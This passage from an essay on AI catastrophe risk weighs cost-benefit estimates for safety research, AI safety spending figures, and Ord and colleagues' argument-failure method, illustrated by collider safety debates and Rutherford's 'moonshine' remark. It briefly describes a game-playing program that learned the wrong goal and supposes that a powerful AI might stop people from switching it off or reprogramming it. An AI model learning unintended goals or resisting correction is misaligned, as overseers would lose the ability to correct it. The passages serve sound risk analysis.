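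Research could still be worth the money. The assumption that spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk is a guess about spending on the scale of a whole economy. In Jones's formula, the first billion dollars removes hardly more risk than the hundredth billion. Research probably doesn't work like that, because the first researchers in a field can take the easiest and most important questions. The result depends more on how much risk each dollar removes than on the value of a life.

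### Counting only people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley propose spending far less than Jones does, but they expect the spending to achieve far more. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, often argue that extinction would be terrible because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would justify extreme sacrifices by the living for tiny reductions in risk, and that no democracy would keep such a policy for long. They therefore use ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

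Shulman and Thornley take their probabilities mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord. For the next hundred years, he puts the existential risk at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Together these give a risk of at least 17% a century, or about 1.85% a decade. Shulman and Thornley count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population of just under 9 billion. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

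They estimate that a package of precautions against all three dangers would cost the United States less than $400 billion over the decade and lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and discount the benefit by 7% a year for ten years. The benefit still comes to $646 billion. About 80% of it, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, and that share alone is more than the package costs.

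The weak point is the estimate that the package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a great many worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and perhaps it is, but they have no data for it. Jones's baseline formula gives a much smaller reduction, though he has no data for his number either. Under his formula, spending $400 billion, about 1.3% of a year's American GDP, would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points, which is less than a twentieth of Shulman and Thornley's figure.

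Most of the package's cost is for pandemic defense, which Shulman and Thornley think is worthwhile even if the only danger is another outbreak like Covid-19. Research on AI safety and governance accounts for at most $10 billion, so a much smaller reduction in risk would justify it. On their cautious valuation, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, which is 1/700 of the AI risk that Ord's estimate implies for the decade. For someone who puts the AI risk at only 1 in 1,000, the research would need to remove about 1.5% of it, which doesn't require solving the whole problem.

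Much smaller probabilities do change the conclusion. In a comment on Chappell's essay, Vasco Grilo guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is 1 in 10 million. Eliminating a risk that small would save 33 American lives on average, worth $330 million at $10 million each. Grilo agreed that AI risk should be investigated to some extent but denied that more research was urgent, and he is right about the urgency if his guess is correct.

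### How much risk is tolerable?

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for the wealth that AI might bring. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) They imagine a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and must decide whether to allow advanced AI. Without it, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With it, AI systems take over the economy and either kill everyone immediately, with probability *p*, or make consumption grow by 30% a year. If total welfare is *W*₀ without AI and *W*₁ when AI goes well, the gamble is worth taking only when (1 − *p*)*W*₁ is greater than *W*₀. The largest tolerable risk is therefore 1 − *W*₀/*W*₁.

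The tolerable risk depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. Growiec and Prettner represent this by the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When it is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit, and the planner tolerates a risk of about 45%. When it is 1.5, which they consider realistic, welfare approaches a ceiling however rich people become, and the tolerable risk is 0.28%. At 2 it is about 0.001%. All three figures assume the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year. Raising the coefficient from 1 to 2 therefore cuts the tolerable risk by a factor of about 40,000, and its value is disputed, so 0.28% would make a poor safety standard.

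The calculation also leaves out the possibility that AI will save lives by curing diseases. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI did so, because people would then be weighing one danger of death against another.

The 0.28% limit applies to building AI and has little to do with whether to study it. At a risk of 0.1%, a planner would go ahead but would still gain from cheap research that reduced the risk. At 5%, the planner would hold back, and research might be the only way to lower the risk enough to proceed.

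Growiec and Prettner make a separate case for research. Even with a coefficient of 1, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. But the planner would give up that much for complete and certain safety, which no research program can offer. They add that the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption even on the low estimate of Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who dismisses talk of extinction. This is misleading, because their calculation assumes that AI has taken over and then allows about a 2% chance that humanity dies out as a result, while LeCun's estimate for the whole chain of events is below 0.01%.

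### What is a finding worth?

Much research tells people whether they need a safeguard, rather than lowering the risk directly as the calculations so far have assumed. The value of information is how much a decision is expected to improve when people learn something before making it.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing 100, and a safeguard that costs 3 would prevent the loss. Waiting costs 1 on average, so it is better than buying the safeguard. Now suppose a test could show for certain whether the danger is real. The safeguard would then be needed only 1% of the time, which would cut the average cost from 1 to 0.03, so the test would be worth up to 0.97.

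Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test detects a real danger 80% of the time but also gives a false alarm in 10% of the cases where there is no danger. It raises an alarm 10.7% of the time, with 0.8% being real dangers and 9.9% false alarms. Buying the safeguard after every alarm costs 0.32 on average. Missed dangers, which occur 0.2% of the time, cost another 0.2. The total is about 0.52, so even this rather poor test is worth 0.48.

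If the test gives false alarms 40% of the time, it is worth nothing. An alarm raises the probability of danger only from 1% to about 2%, and the expected loss of 2 is still less than the price of the safeguard, so a sensible person would wait whatever the result. Buying the safeguard after every alarm would cost 1.41 on average, which is worse than never testing.

| What people do | Average cost | Value of the test |
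|---|---|---|
| Fit the safeguard without testing | 3.00 | |
| Wait without testing | 1.00 | |
| Use a perfect test | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Use a test with 80% detection and 10% false alarms | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Have a test with 80% detection and 40% false alarms, and ignore it | 1.00 | 0 |

If the test detects a real danger 80% of the time, it stops being useful once its false alarm rate exceeds about 26%. Its value also depends on how likely the danger was to begin with. If the probability is 0.1% instead of 1%, a perfect test is worth only about 0.1. Information can never be worth more than the expected loss, so the stakes alone don't justify an unlimited research budget.

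Research is also useful to people who aren't worried about the risk. If the probability of danger is 5%, the expected loss from waiting is 5, and people will fit the safeguard even without a test. A perfect test would then be worth 2.85, nearly all of it from the 95% chance of showing that the safeguard was unnecessary. An AI company that fears needless regulation therefore has reason to want good research on the risk, provided that regulators would listen to reassuring results.

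Researchers may also find a cheaper safeguard. If they reduce its price from 3 to 0.5, people should install it, because waiting costs 1. This kind of research can be worthwhile even if nobody ever learns whether the danger was real.

### When does research pay?

The example shows three conditions that research must meet to be worth doing. It must be able to change somebody's decision, which the test with too many false alarms could not do. People must be able to act on a bad result. If no safeguard exists, the expected loss is 1 with or without a perfect test. The result must also arrive in time. If there is an even chance that the perfect test will come too late, its value falls from 0.97 to about 0.49.

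Findings about AI may not change the decisions that matter. Jones told Gilson that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each company can reason that if it slows down, the others will go ahead anyway, and that it may be safer than they are. Shulman and Thornley describe a related problem called the winner's curse. If several developers judge the danger of a system differently, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to release the system. Shared research could help by bringing their estimates closer together. It would do much less about competition, because a company may understand the danger and still fear losing the race. In that case the findings would have to change governments' decisions.

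In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of Aston University described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. Society can easily change a technology while it is young, but can't yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive.

The same example illustrates the dilemma. Early on, the safeguard costs 3, but the only available test may be the useless one with 40% false alarms. Later there may be a perfect test, but suppose that fitting the safeguard by then costs 60. The average cost with the test is then 0.6, so the test is worth 0.4 instead of 0.97. If the late safeguard costs more than 100, nobody will buy it and the perfect test is worthless. Research can help by improving the early test or by keeping the late safeguard cheap, for instance by finding ways to build systems that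 people can still correct after millions of users depend on them.

Collingridge preferred to keep technologies easy to change. He recommended small steps, flexible designs and decisions spread among many people, so that society could learn from its mistakes before they became too serious. This seems sensible for most technologies. Growiec and Prettner argue that it would fail for an AI powerful enough to take control, because such a system would stop people from switching it off or reprogramming it. People would have to get its goals right on the first attempt that mattered. If so, research has to come early, when the evidence is weakest. If AI instead becomes dangerous gradually, and weaker systems first fail in revealing ways, researchers will have more chances to learn from those failures and will depend less on prediction.

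The *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, calls a similar predicament an "evidence dilemma". Acting early on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting may leave society unprepared. Fergusq, the commenter who rejected Chappell's premises, quoted this passage and complained that it created a sense of urgency without strong evidence. The complaint is reasonable for an early ban, but early research is how people would get stronger evidence.

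### Is AI risk neglected?

Fergusq's more practical objection was that safety research would be a poor use of money even if superintelligence had a 1% chance of arriving within ten years. The objection relies on a test popular in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good. Under this test, a problem deserves more effort if it is important, neglected by others, and tractable, meaning that extra effort would make a difference. Fergusq thinks AI risk is neither neglected nor tractable.

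Total spending on AI runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Big American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) includes a forecast that the largest American cloud computing companies alone will invest about $800 billion in 2026, though not all of that is for AI.

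Nobody has a reliable total for spending on AI safety. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page from EA Crux Project, estimates it at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year worldwide, which would be about one dollar for every thousand invested in AI. The estimate is very rough, partly because people disagree about what to include. For example, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) reports that Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, has raised $8 billion. The company's stated goal is to build a safe superintelligence. Counting this money as safety spending would make the total far larger, but a critic could count all of it as investment in building AI instead.

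Government budgets are easier to check. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests the most advanced models, has about £66 million a year and is the best-funded body of its kind. The same article puts its American counterpart's budget at only $10 million. The think tank IFP puts the American agency's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million to do the work the government's AI plan assigns to it. Britain's institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that the project has £27 million for about 60 projects, with support from several AI companies.

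*Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column in Mint, reports an estimate by the research firm Glass.ai that about 3% of staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work full time on safety. The firm searched public profiles and websites and found 373 such people among more than 11,000 employees. xAI did not respond. The other three companies said the figure was too low but did not supply a better one, and Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams.

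Safety has a similarly small share of published research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that Georgetown University researchers put it at 2% of all AI research, although the number of safety papers more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022. The researchers defined safety broadly, to include much more than existential risk.

A small share doesn't prove neglect, though. Most of the trillion dollars pays for chips and buildings, and inspecting a building costs less than constructing it. Useful work that nobody is funding is a better sign of neglect, and the gap in the American agency's budget looks like an example. On the other hand, Shulman and Thornley proposed $10 billion over a decade, or $1 billion a year. If the wiki's estimate is anywhere near right, the world already spends about that much, although their proposal was for the American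 government alone.

In *The Flood*, Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to become very rich when their firms go public and to spend some of their wealth on AI safety. He is writing about political advocacy, and he worries that only a handful of organizations in Washington can use such sums well. If research has the same problem, it will lack capable people and institutions, and doubling its budget would produce less than twice the results.

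So fergusq is partly right. AI risk is much less neglected than it was in 2020, when the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, by an estimate that Growiec and Prettner cite. But this matters mainly for deciding where a donor's next dollar should go. David Mathers, who replied to fergusq, made the same distinction. He gives his own money to animal welfare and isn't sure how much effective altruists should spend on AI safety, but he thinks society as a whole should devote some resources to it.

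### Can anyone do anything about it?

The objection that AI risk is intractable is more serious, because money can't fix it. Fergusq expects something quite different to replace present systems, and so regards most safety research as a sidetrack. Mathers suggested in reply that anyone who thinks there is some chance that present methods will lead to superintelligence should also accept some chance that present safety research is relevant to it.

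Researchers have learned from existing systems. In one experiment that Shulman and Thornley describe, a team trained a program to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When the team moved the coin, the program still played skillfully but ignored it and kept heading right. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only as long as the coin stayed in its usual place. The program was harmless, but the experiment showed how a system can do well throughout training and still learn the wrong goal. A more capable system could in principle fail in the same way with worse results.

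Finding such faults is easier than fixing them. Testing can reveal a failure but can't prove that no others remain. Growiec and Prettner report that the industry has no clear consensus on how to give AI the right goals. Its main plan is to have each generation of AI help train and supervise the next, slightly more capable one. Some critics believe that present methods can never make a very powerful system safe. Research that proved them right would still be valuable, but again only if it persuaded people not to build one.

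How much these doubts weaken the case for research depends on how strong they are. For someone who puts the risk of catastrophe over the next decade at 1 in 1,000, $10 billion of research has to remove about 1.5% of that risk to break even. If this person sees a 10% chance that work on today's systems will apply to a superintelligence, the research has to remove 15% of the risk when it does apply, which is demanding but conceivable. If the chance is only 1%, the research would have to remove more than the whole risk, so $10 billion is too much, but $100 million would still break even if it removed about 1.5% of the risk when the work applies.

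## Can an argument that a catastrophe is impossible be taken at face value?

Anyone who relies on a tiny estimate of a risk, or on an argument that a catastrophe is impossible, has to consider that the reasoning might be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out in *Probing the Improbable* that, for very small risks, the chance of a mistake can matter far more than the estimate. This applies to estimates of AI risk as low as Vasco Grilo's, which make research on the subject look much less urgent, and to the stronger claim some people make that AI could never cause a catastrophe.

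### The formula

Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. Strictly speaking, that is the probability of disaster if the report's argument is sound. Let X stand for the disaster and A for the argument being sound. The laws of probability then give:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. The second term of the sum covers argument failure, where the reasoning behind the estimate is mistaken.

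Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and that, if it is, the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of disaster, bringing the total to just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Even if the report had called the disaster impossible, the total would still be one in a million.

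The formula matters much less for ordinary risks. Adding 0.001 percentage points to a risk of 10% barely changes it, but adding the same amount to a risk of 0.001% doubles it.

Nearly all of the increase in the example depends on P(X|not A), the hardest number to estimate. If the disaster had only a one-in-a-million chance when the argument is flawed, the total would be about two in a billion, which is hardly worse than the report's figure. A mistake in an engineer's proof that a bridge is safe doesn't mean the bridge will fall. P(X|not A) can't be calculated from the formula, and is roughly the probability a reasonable person would give the disaster without the argument.

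Retraction rates also give evidence of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study which found that journals had retracted about 1 in 16,000 biomedical papers. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions are for honest mistakes, and many flawed papers stay in print. But biomedical papers may be less reliable than physics papers, and a flawed paper can still reach the right conclusion.

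### Theory, model and calculation

An argument about risk can fail because the background theory is inadequate, because the model that applies the theory leaves out something important, or because someone makes a mistake in the calculations. For example, if the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model a 99% chance of being adequate, and the calculations a 99.9% chance of being correct, the argument has about a 1.2% chance of failing.

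NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. To find out how common such simple mistakes are, Ord and colleagues looked at hospitals, where a wrong number can kill a patient. Staff typically made some kind of error in about 5% of the drugs they administered, and got the dose wrong in 1% to 2%. Risk analysts have more time to check their work, so Ord and colleagues suggest a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding or copying errors. Many of those errors were probably harmless, but someone writing a long safety argument has many chances to make a harmful one.

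Their example of a failed model comes from Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in the Pacific on March 1, 1954. The designers expected an explosion equivalent to 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but got 15 million. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, where it killed one of the crew. The designers were working in one of the most exact sciences, understood the underlying physics, and knew how much was at stake. But their model ignored the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb, which turned out to supply most of the energy.

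Ord and colleagues' main example of a failed theory is less convincing. Lord Kelvin calculated the Earth's age from the rate at which it loses heat. *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth*, published in American Scientist, puts his first estimate at between 24 million and 400 million years, while the true figure is about 4.5 billion. Ord and colleagues blame his ignorance of radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within and had not yet been discovered. But the article argues that his error was to assume that heat escapes from the interior only by conduction, as it does through a solid. If hot material deep in the Earth also moves, it keeps carrying heat upward, and the outer layers stay warm for much longer. John Perry, one of Kelvin's assistants, pointed this out in 1895, before the discovery of radioactivity, but could not convince the scientific establishment.

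So Kelvin's model was at fault, and Perry had found the problem without any new physics. This makes the case a better argument for research than the usual version, because Kelvin's contemporaries could have taken Perry seriously, whereas nobody can check for a discovery that hasn't been made yet.

### The Brookhaven collider

Ord and colleagues tested their approach on particle colliders. In 1999 Brookhaven, a laboratory near New York City, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied in *Scientific American* that this was not credible, but he mentioned another speculative possibility, that the collider might produce particles called strangelets. He thought a disaster from strangelets was implausible too, but the press took up the story. *The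 Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that before the end of the month the laboratory's director had asked four scientists, including Wilczek, for a safety report.

A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary matter. If it had a negative charge, it might attract atomic nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that this would require four unlikely conditions. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, their stable form would have to be negatively charged, and RHIC, a particle collider, would have to be able to make them. They also cited cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been striking the Moon for billions of years. Iron nuclei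 alone have collided there about 10²⁸ times without destroying the Moon.

Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, saw a gap in the argument about the Moon. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up, but one made by two beams colliding head-on might be almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, considered cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Any slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in newly forming stars and eventually blow them up. Since astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy every thousand years, Dar and colleagues calculated that the risk from RHIC was at most 2 in a billion per year. They concluded that the collider could safely run for 500 million years.

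The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that this doesn't follow. Over 500 million years, an annual risk of 2 in a billion makes the Earth's destruction more likely than not. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2000) also converts the figures into expected deaths. For ten years of running, Dar and colleagues put the risk at no more than 2 in 100 million, which means up to 120 expected deaths in a population of 6 billion. The Brookhaven report's most cautious limit was 1 in 100,000, or up to 60,000 expected deaths. An earlier version had put that limit at 1 in 10,000 and called it "a comfortable margin of error". A later version dropped the phrase after Kent complained.

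These were upper limits, and Kent acknowledged that the real risk might be zero. Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on theory and treated the cosmic-ray evidence as extra reassurance. But if the theory was wrong, only the limits remained, and they were not very reassuring.

Kent argued, by analogy with British rules on radioactive waste, that the acceptable risk of killing everyone was well below 1 in 10¹⁵ per year. No ordinary safety argument could establish a risk that low. If the argument had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of catastrophe in the case where it was flawed would have to be below 1 in 100 billion per year.

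Kent made mistakes of his own. The published version of his paper doubled the Brookhaven report's most cautious limit, and he corrected this only in 2015, after the legal scholar Eric Johnson queried it. In the correction, he multiplies 1 in 10,000 by 0.36788 and gets 1 in 36,788, when the answer is about 1 in 27,000. Neither mistake damages his case, but they show how easy it is to make errors even in a careful paper about risk. Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the argument by Dar and colleagues. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is far larger than the risk it was supposed to bound.

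### A flaw, a correction and a flaw in the correction

RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Nick Bostrom published another objection in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005). They argued that the Earth's survival cannot show that planet-destroying events are rare, because nobody is left to observe a planet's destruction from that planet. This is a selection effect, a distortion that occurs when the cases people can observe are not a random sample.

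This hardly affects the argument about strangelets, although Ord and colleagues present it as a flaw in an argument that was pivotal to RHIC's safety assessment. Mars could have turned into strange matter without killing anyone on Earth, so its survival is real evidence, as is the scarcity of exploding stars in other galaxies. The flaw matters mainly for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path, so nobody could see it happen elsewhere and survive. The Brookhaven report had put this risk below 2 in 10³⁶, on the grounds that countless cosmic-ray collisions had not set it off.

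Tegmark and Bostrom replaced that reasoning with an argument from the Earth's age. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, so the disasters probably strike any given place less than once in a billion years. They then used the Brookhaven report's comparison between natural and artificial collisions to conclude that the risk from colliders was below 1 in a trillion per year.

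Kent found what he called a fundamental error in this argument as well. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, he argued that an asteroid or strangelet can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed. Frequent disasters would therefore reduce the number of early and late planets alike, and we could not infer their frequency from the Earth's age. His objection is weaker against vacuum decay, which would wreck a region of space whether or not it contained planets yet. But he also noted that, on cautious assumptions, natural collisions might be only 10 times as dangerous as RHIC's, not 1,000 times, which would raise the limit to 1 in 10 billion.

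RHIC made its final collisions on February 6, 2026, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026). The Earth's survival doesn't show who was right about the risk, because the Earth would almost certainly have survived even if the risk had been 1 in 100,000.

### Why the later argument was stronger

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started in 2008, was much more powerful. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the case for the LHC's safety kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, other physicists showed that the LHC might. In 2003 a CERN group replied that any black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that nobody had observed. A pioneer of the theory then questioned it, and CERN commissioned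 another study.

The study, Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, has several layers of argument, and each layer starts by assuming that the previous one has failed:

1. Tiny black holes should evaporate almost instantly, for reasons that don't depend only on Hawking's original calculation.
2. If they don't evaporate, many should have an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have produced black holes like these too, and the charge would have made them stop inside the Earth or the Sun, both of which have survived. A black hole could lose its charge, but only through quantum effects similar to those that should make it evaporate.
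3. If black holes are both stable and neutral, the danger depends on the distance below which gravity stops behaving in the familiar way. If this is less than about 20 nanometers, a black hole would grow too slowly to matter during the Sun's lifetime. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometers, cosmic rays would have created black holes that destroyed white dwarfs, very dense stars that astronomers know have lasted at least a billion years. The two ranges overlap, so no dangerous distance remains.

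When Giddings and Mangano were uncertain, they chose the assumption least favorable to safety. For example, they assumed that black holes would grow at the fastest rate inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star. Several separate things would have to go wrong for their conclusion to fail, which makes their argument stronger than a single chain of reasoning that one error can ruin.

The people checking the argument were less independent. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's official report, found no danger, and Mangano was one of its five authors. Johnson quotes Ellis later calling such reviews "a foregone conclusion". Ellis meant that the cosmic-ray argument always settles the matter, but a reviewer who is sure of the answer is less likely to notice a mistake.

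Even so, Ord and colleagues argued that the report should not settle the question. Suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC, and that only 1 in 10,000 arguments of this quality is seriously flawed. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

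Physicists had at least part of such an argument. Jaffe and colleagues had pointed out that the assumptions needed to defeat the cosmic-ray evidence would not make dangerous strangelets more likely. Similarly, a mistake in the white dwarf calculation would not cause black holes to form, survive and lose their charge. A figure below 0.15% therefore seems reasonable, although the official conclusion of "no danger" rests on an unstated judgment about that figure.

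### Objections to the method

If no argument is ever certain, nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for this to happen, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. Johnson makes a similar point about a physicist who joked that the LHC had a minuscule chance of producing dragons. Quantum mechanics allows a minuscule chance of almost anything, but the critics were worried about black holes because published physics gave a specific reason to think the LHC might make them. This reply depends on whether people can tell a plausible mechanism from an imaginary one, which is harder for new technologies than for pencils.

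Another objection is that a mistake could equally mean the risk is lower than reported. This is true in general, but a risk reported as one in a billion can't be much lower, while it could be far higher. People who are nearly certain of doom have as much reason to doubt themselves as people who are nearly certain of safety, and for very high estimates, allowing for error lowers the risk. Suppose someone argues that AI is 99% likely to destroy humanity. If the argument has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5% in that case, the total falls to about 80%.

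The method also applies to the paper that proposed it. Ord and colleagues suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. The risk in their original example would then be 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in 10 million, which is still 100 times the reported figure. This is a good answer to doubts about the method, but it doesn't answer the objection that Ord and colleagues' guess for P(X|not A) was far too high.

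### An argument that AI cannot become dangerous

Suppose someone argues that AI can never cause a catastrophe because people will always be able to switch it off. If the argument is sound, the risk is zero. The overall risk is therefore the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Total risk if a flaw means a 10% chance of catastrophe | Total risk if a flaw means a 1% chance | Total risk if a flaw means a 0.1% chance |
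|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |

The top row seems closer to the truth for most arguments of this kind. Physicists had well-tested theories and evidence from billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, and there is no comparable natural evidence about superintelligent machines. An argument about AI can also fail as the Castle Bravo model did, by leaving something out. For example, it may be correct about language models but not apply to whatever replaces them.

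A skeptic can still get a very low total probability by showing that a catastrophe would be extremely unlikely even if the argument failed. That requires evidence about AI, which the formula does not provide.

Additional arguments can help a great deal. Suppose the skeptic also argues that AI systems would have no motive to seize power, and that each argument would be enough on its own. If each has a 1 in 10 chance of being flawed and they are independent, both fail only 1 time in 100. A third would reduce this to 1 in 1,000. (A catastrophe might be more likely if all three failed than if only one did, so the total risk need not fall as fast.)

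But arguments about AI are rarely independent. All three might assume that future systems will resemble today's. If that assumption has a 5% chance of being wrong, and all three arguments fail without it, there is at least a 5% chance that they all fail. Adding more arguments that depend on the same assumption can't lower that minimum. To get below that, the skeptic needs an argument that still works if future systems are very different, and critics who are free to attack it. Ord and colleagues recommend a "red team" of such critics, whose job is to show that the danger is real.

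## What did experts call impossible that then happened?

Nothing has happened so far to contradict the physicists who called colliders safe, but the precautionary argument relies on experts whose claims of impossibility proved wrong. A claim of impossibility is a confident statement that something can't happen, or won't happen for so long that people can ignore it. The most famous ones, which may not be typical, concern nuclear energy, airplanes and space travel. Writers on AI risk tend to copy these claims from one another, and the original statements are often more careful than the versions they repeat. Some of the quotations have no known source.

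### Rutherford's moonshine

On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke about transmutation at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. Transmutation here means changing one element into another by firing particles at its nuclei. At the same session, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton described a new machine that accelerated protons through 700 kilovolts. They had used it to break up lithium, boron and fluorine.

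According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), *Nature*'s report of the session, Rutherford warned that hopes of getting power from such experiments were "the merest moonshine". The *Times* of London gave more of his reasoning, in a passage that *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, reproduces. He said that a collision might release far more energy than the proton brought to it, but that experimenters could not expect to gain energy on average. A nucleus is so small that nearly all the protons miss, and the machine uses energy to accelerate every one of them.

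Rutherford was right about proton beams, and no power station uses them today. According to Europhysics News (2011), his remark is true of a single reaction and fails only for a chain reaction. Newspapers soon left out this context. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a cabled report in the Otago Daily Times in his native New Zealand, had him dismissing the release of atomic energy in general. Today in Science History's *Moonshine Quotes* gives another wording, in which the energy is "a very poor kind of thing". All the versions are journalists' reports, and they share the word "moonshine" but differ in the rest.

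The context doesn't fully excuse Rutherford, though. The published edition of the physicist Leo Szilard's memoirs quotes a broader statement of his from a 1939 biography. He said people could not control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value, and "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so". That forecast covers every possible method, and the poor performance of proton beams was weak evidence for it. A better tool was already available, because James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's own laboratory in 1932. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them, and *Nature*'s report of the Leicester session predicts that they will prove "a very powerful weapon of research".

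The historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford didn't mean what he said. According to *Advent calendar #23*, Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and played the idea down to delay a terrible new weapon as long as possible. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also mentions Rutherford's fear that people might unleash this energy before they had learned to live in peace. But this fear doesn't show that he was hiding his real view in 1933, and his remarks about protons make sense without a secret motive.

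If Jenkin is right, this is a case of an expert misleading the public about a danger, not of expert error. Toby Ord, who mentions the theory in a footnote to *The Precipice*, thinks the case still shows that people should not trust confident public statements by leading authorities. Michael Aird replies in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020) that the lesson would then apply mainly where experts might have a reason to hide what they think.

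### The missing element

Szilard, a Hungarian who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in a newspaper. He recalled in interviews, which his widow published in *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968), that he was walking through London and stopped for a traffic light at Southampton Row. As he crossed, he realized that some element might emit two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. Each of those neutrons could split another atom, and so on. With enough of the element in one place, the reaction would sustain itself without an accelerator. After 80 doublings, it would be splitting about 10²⁴ atoms at a time, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

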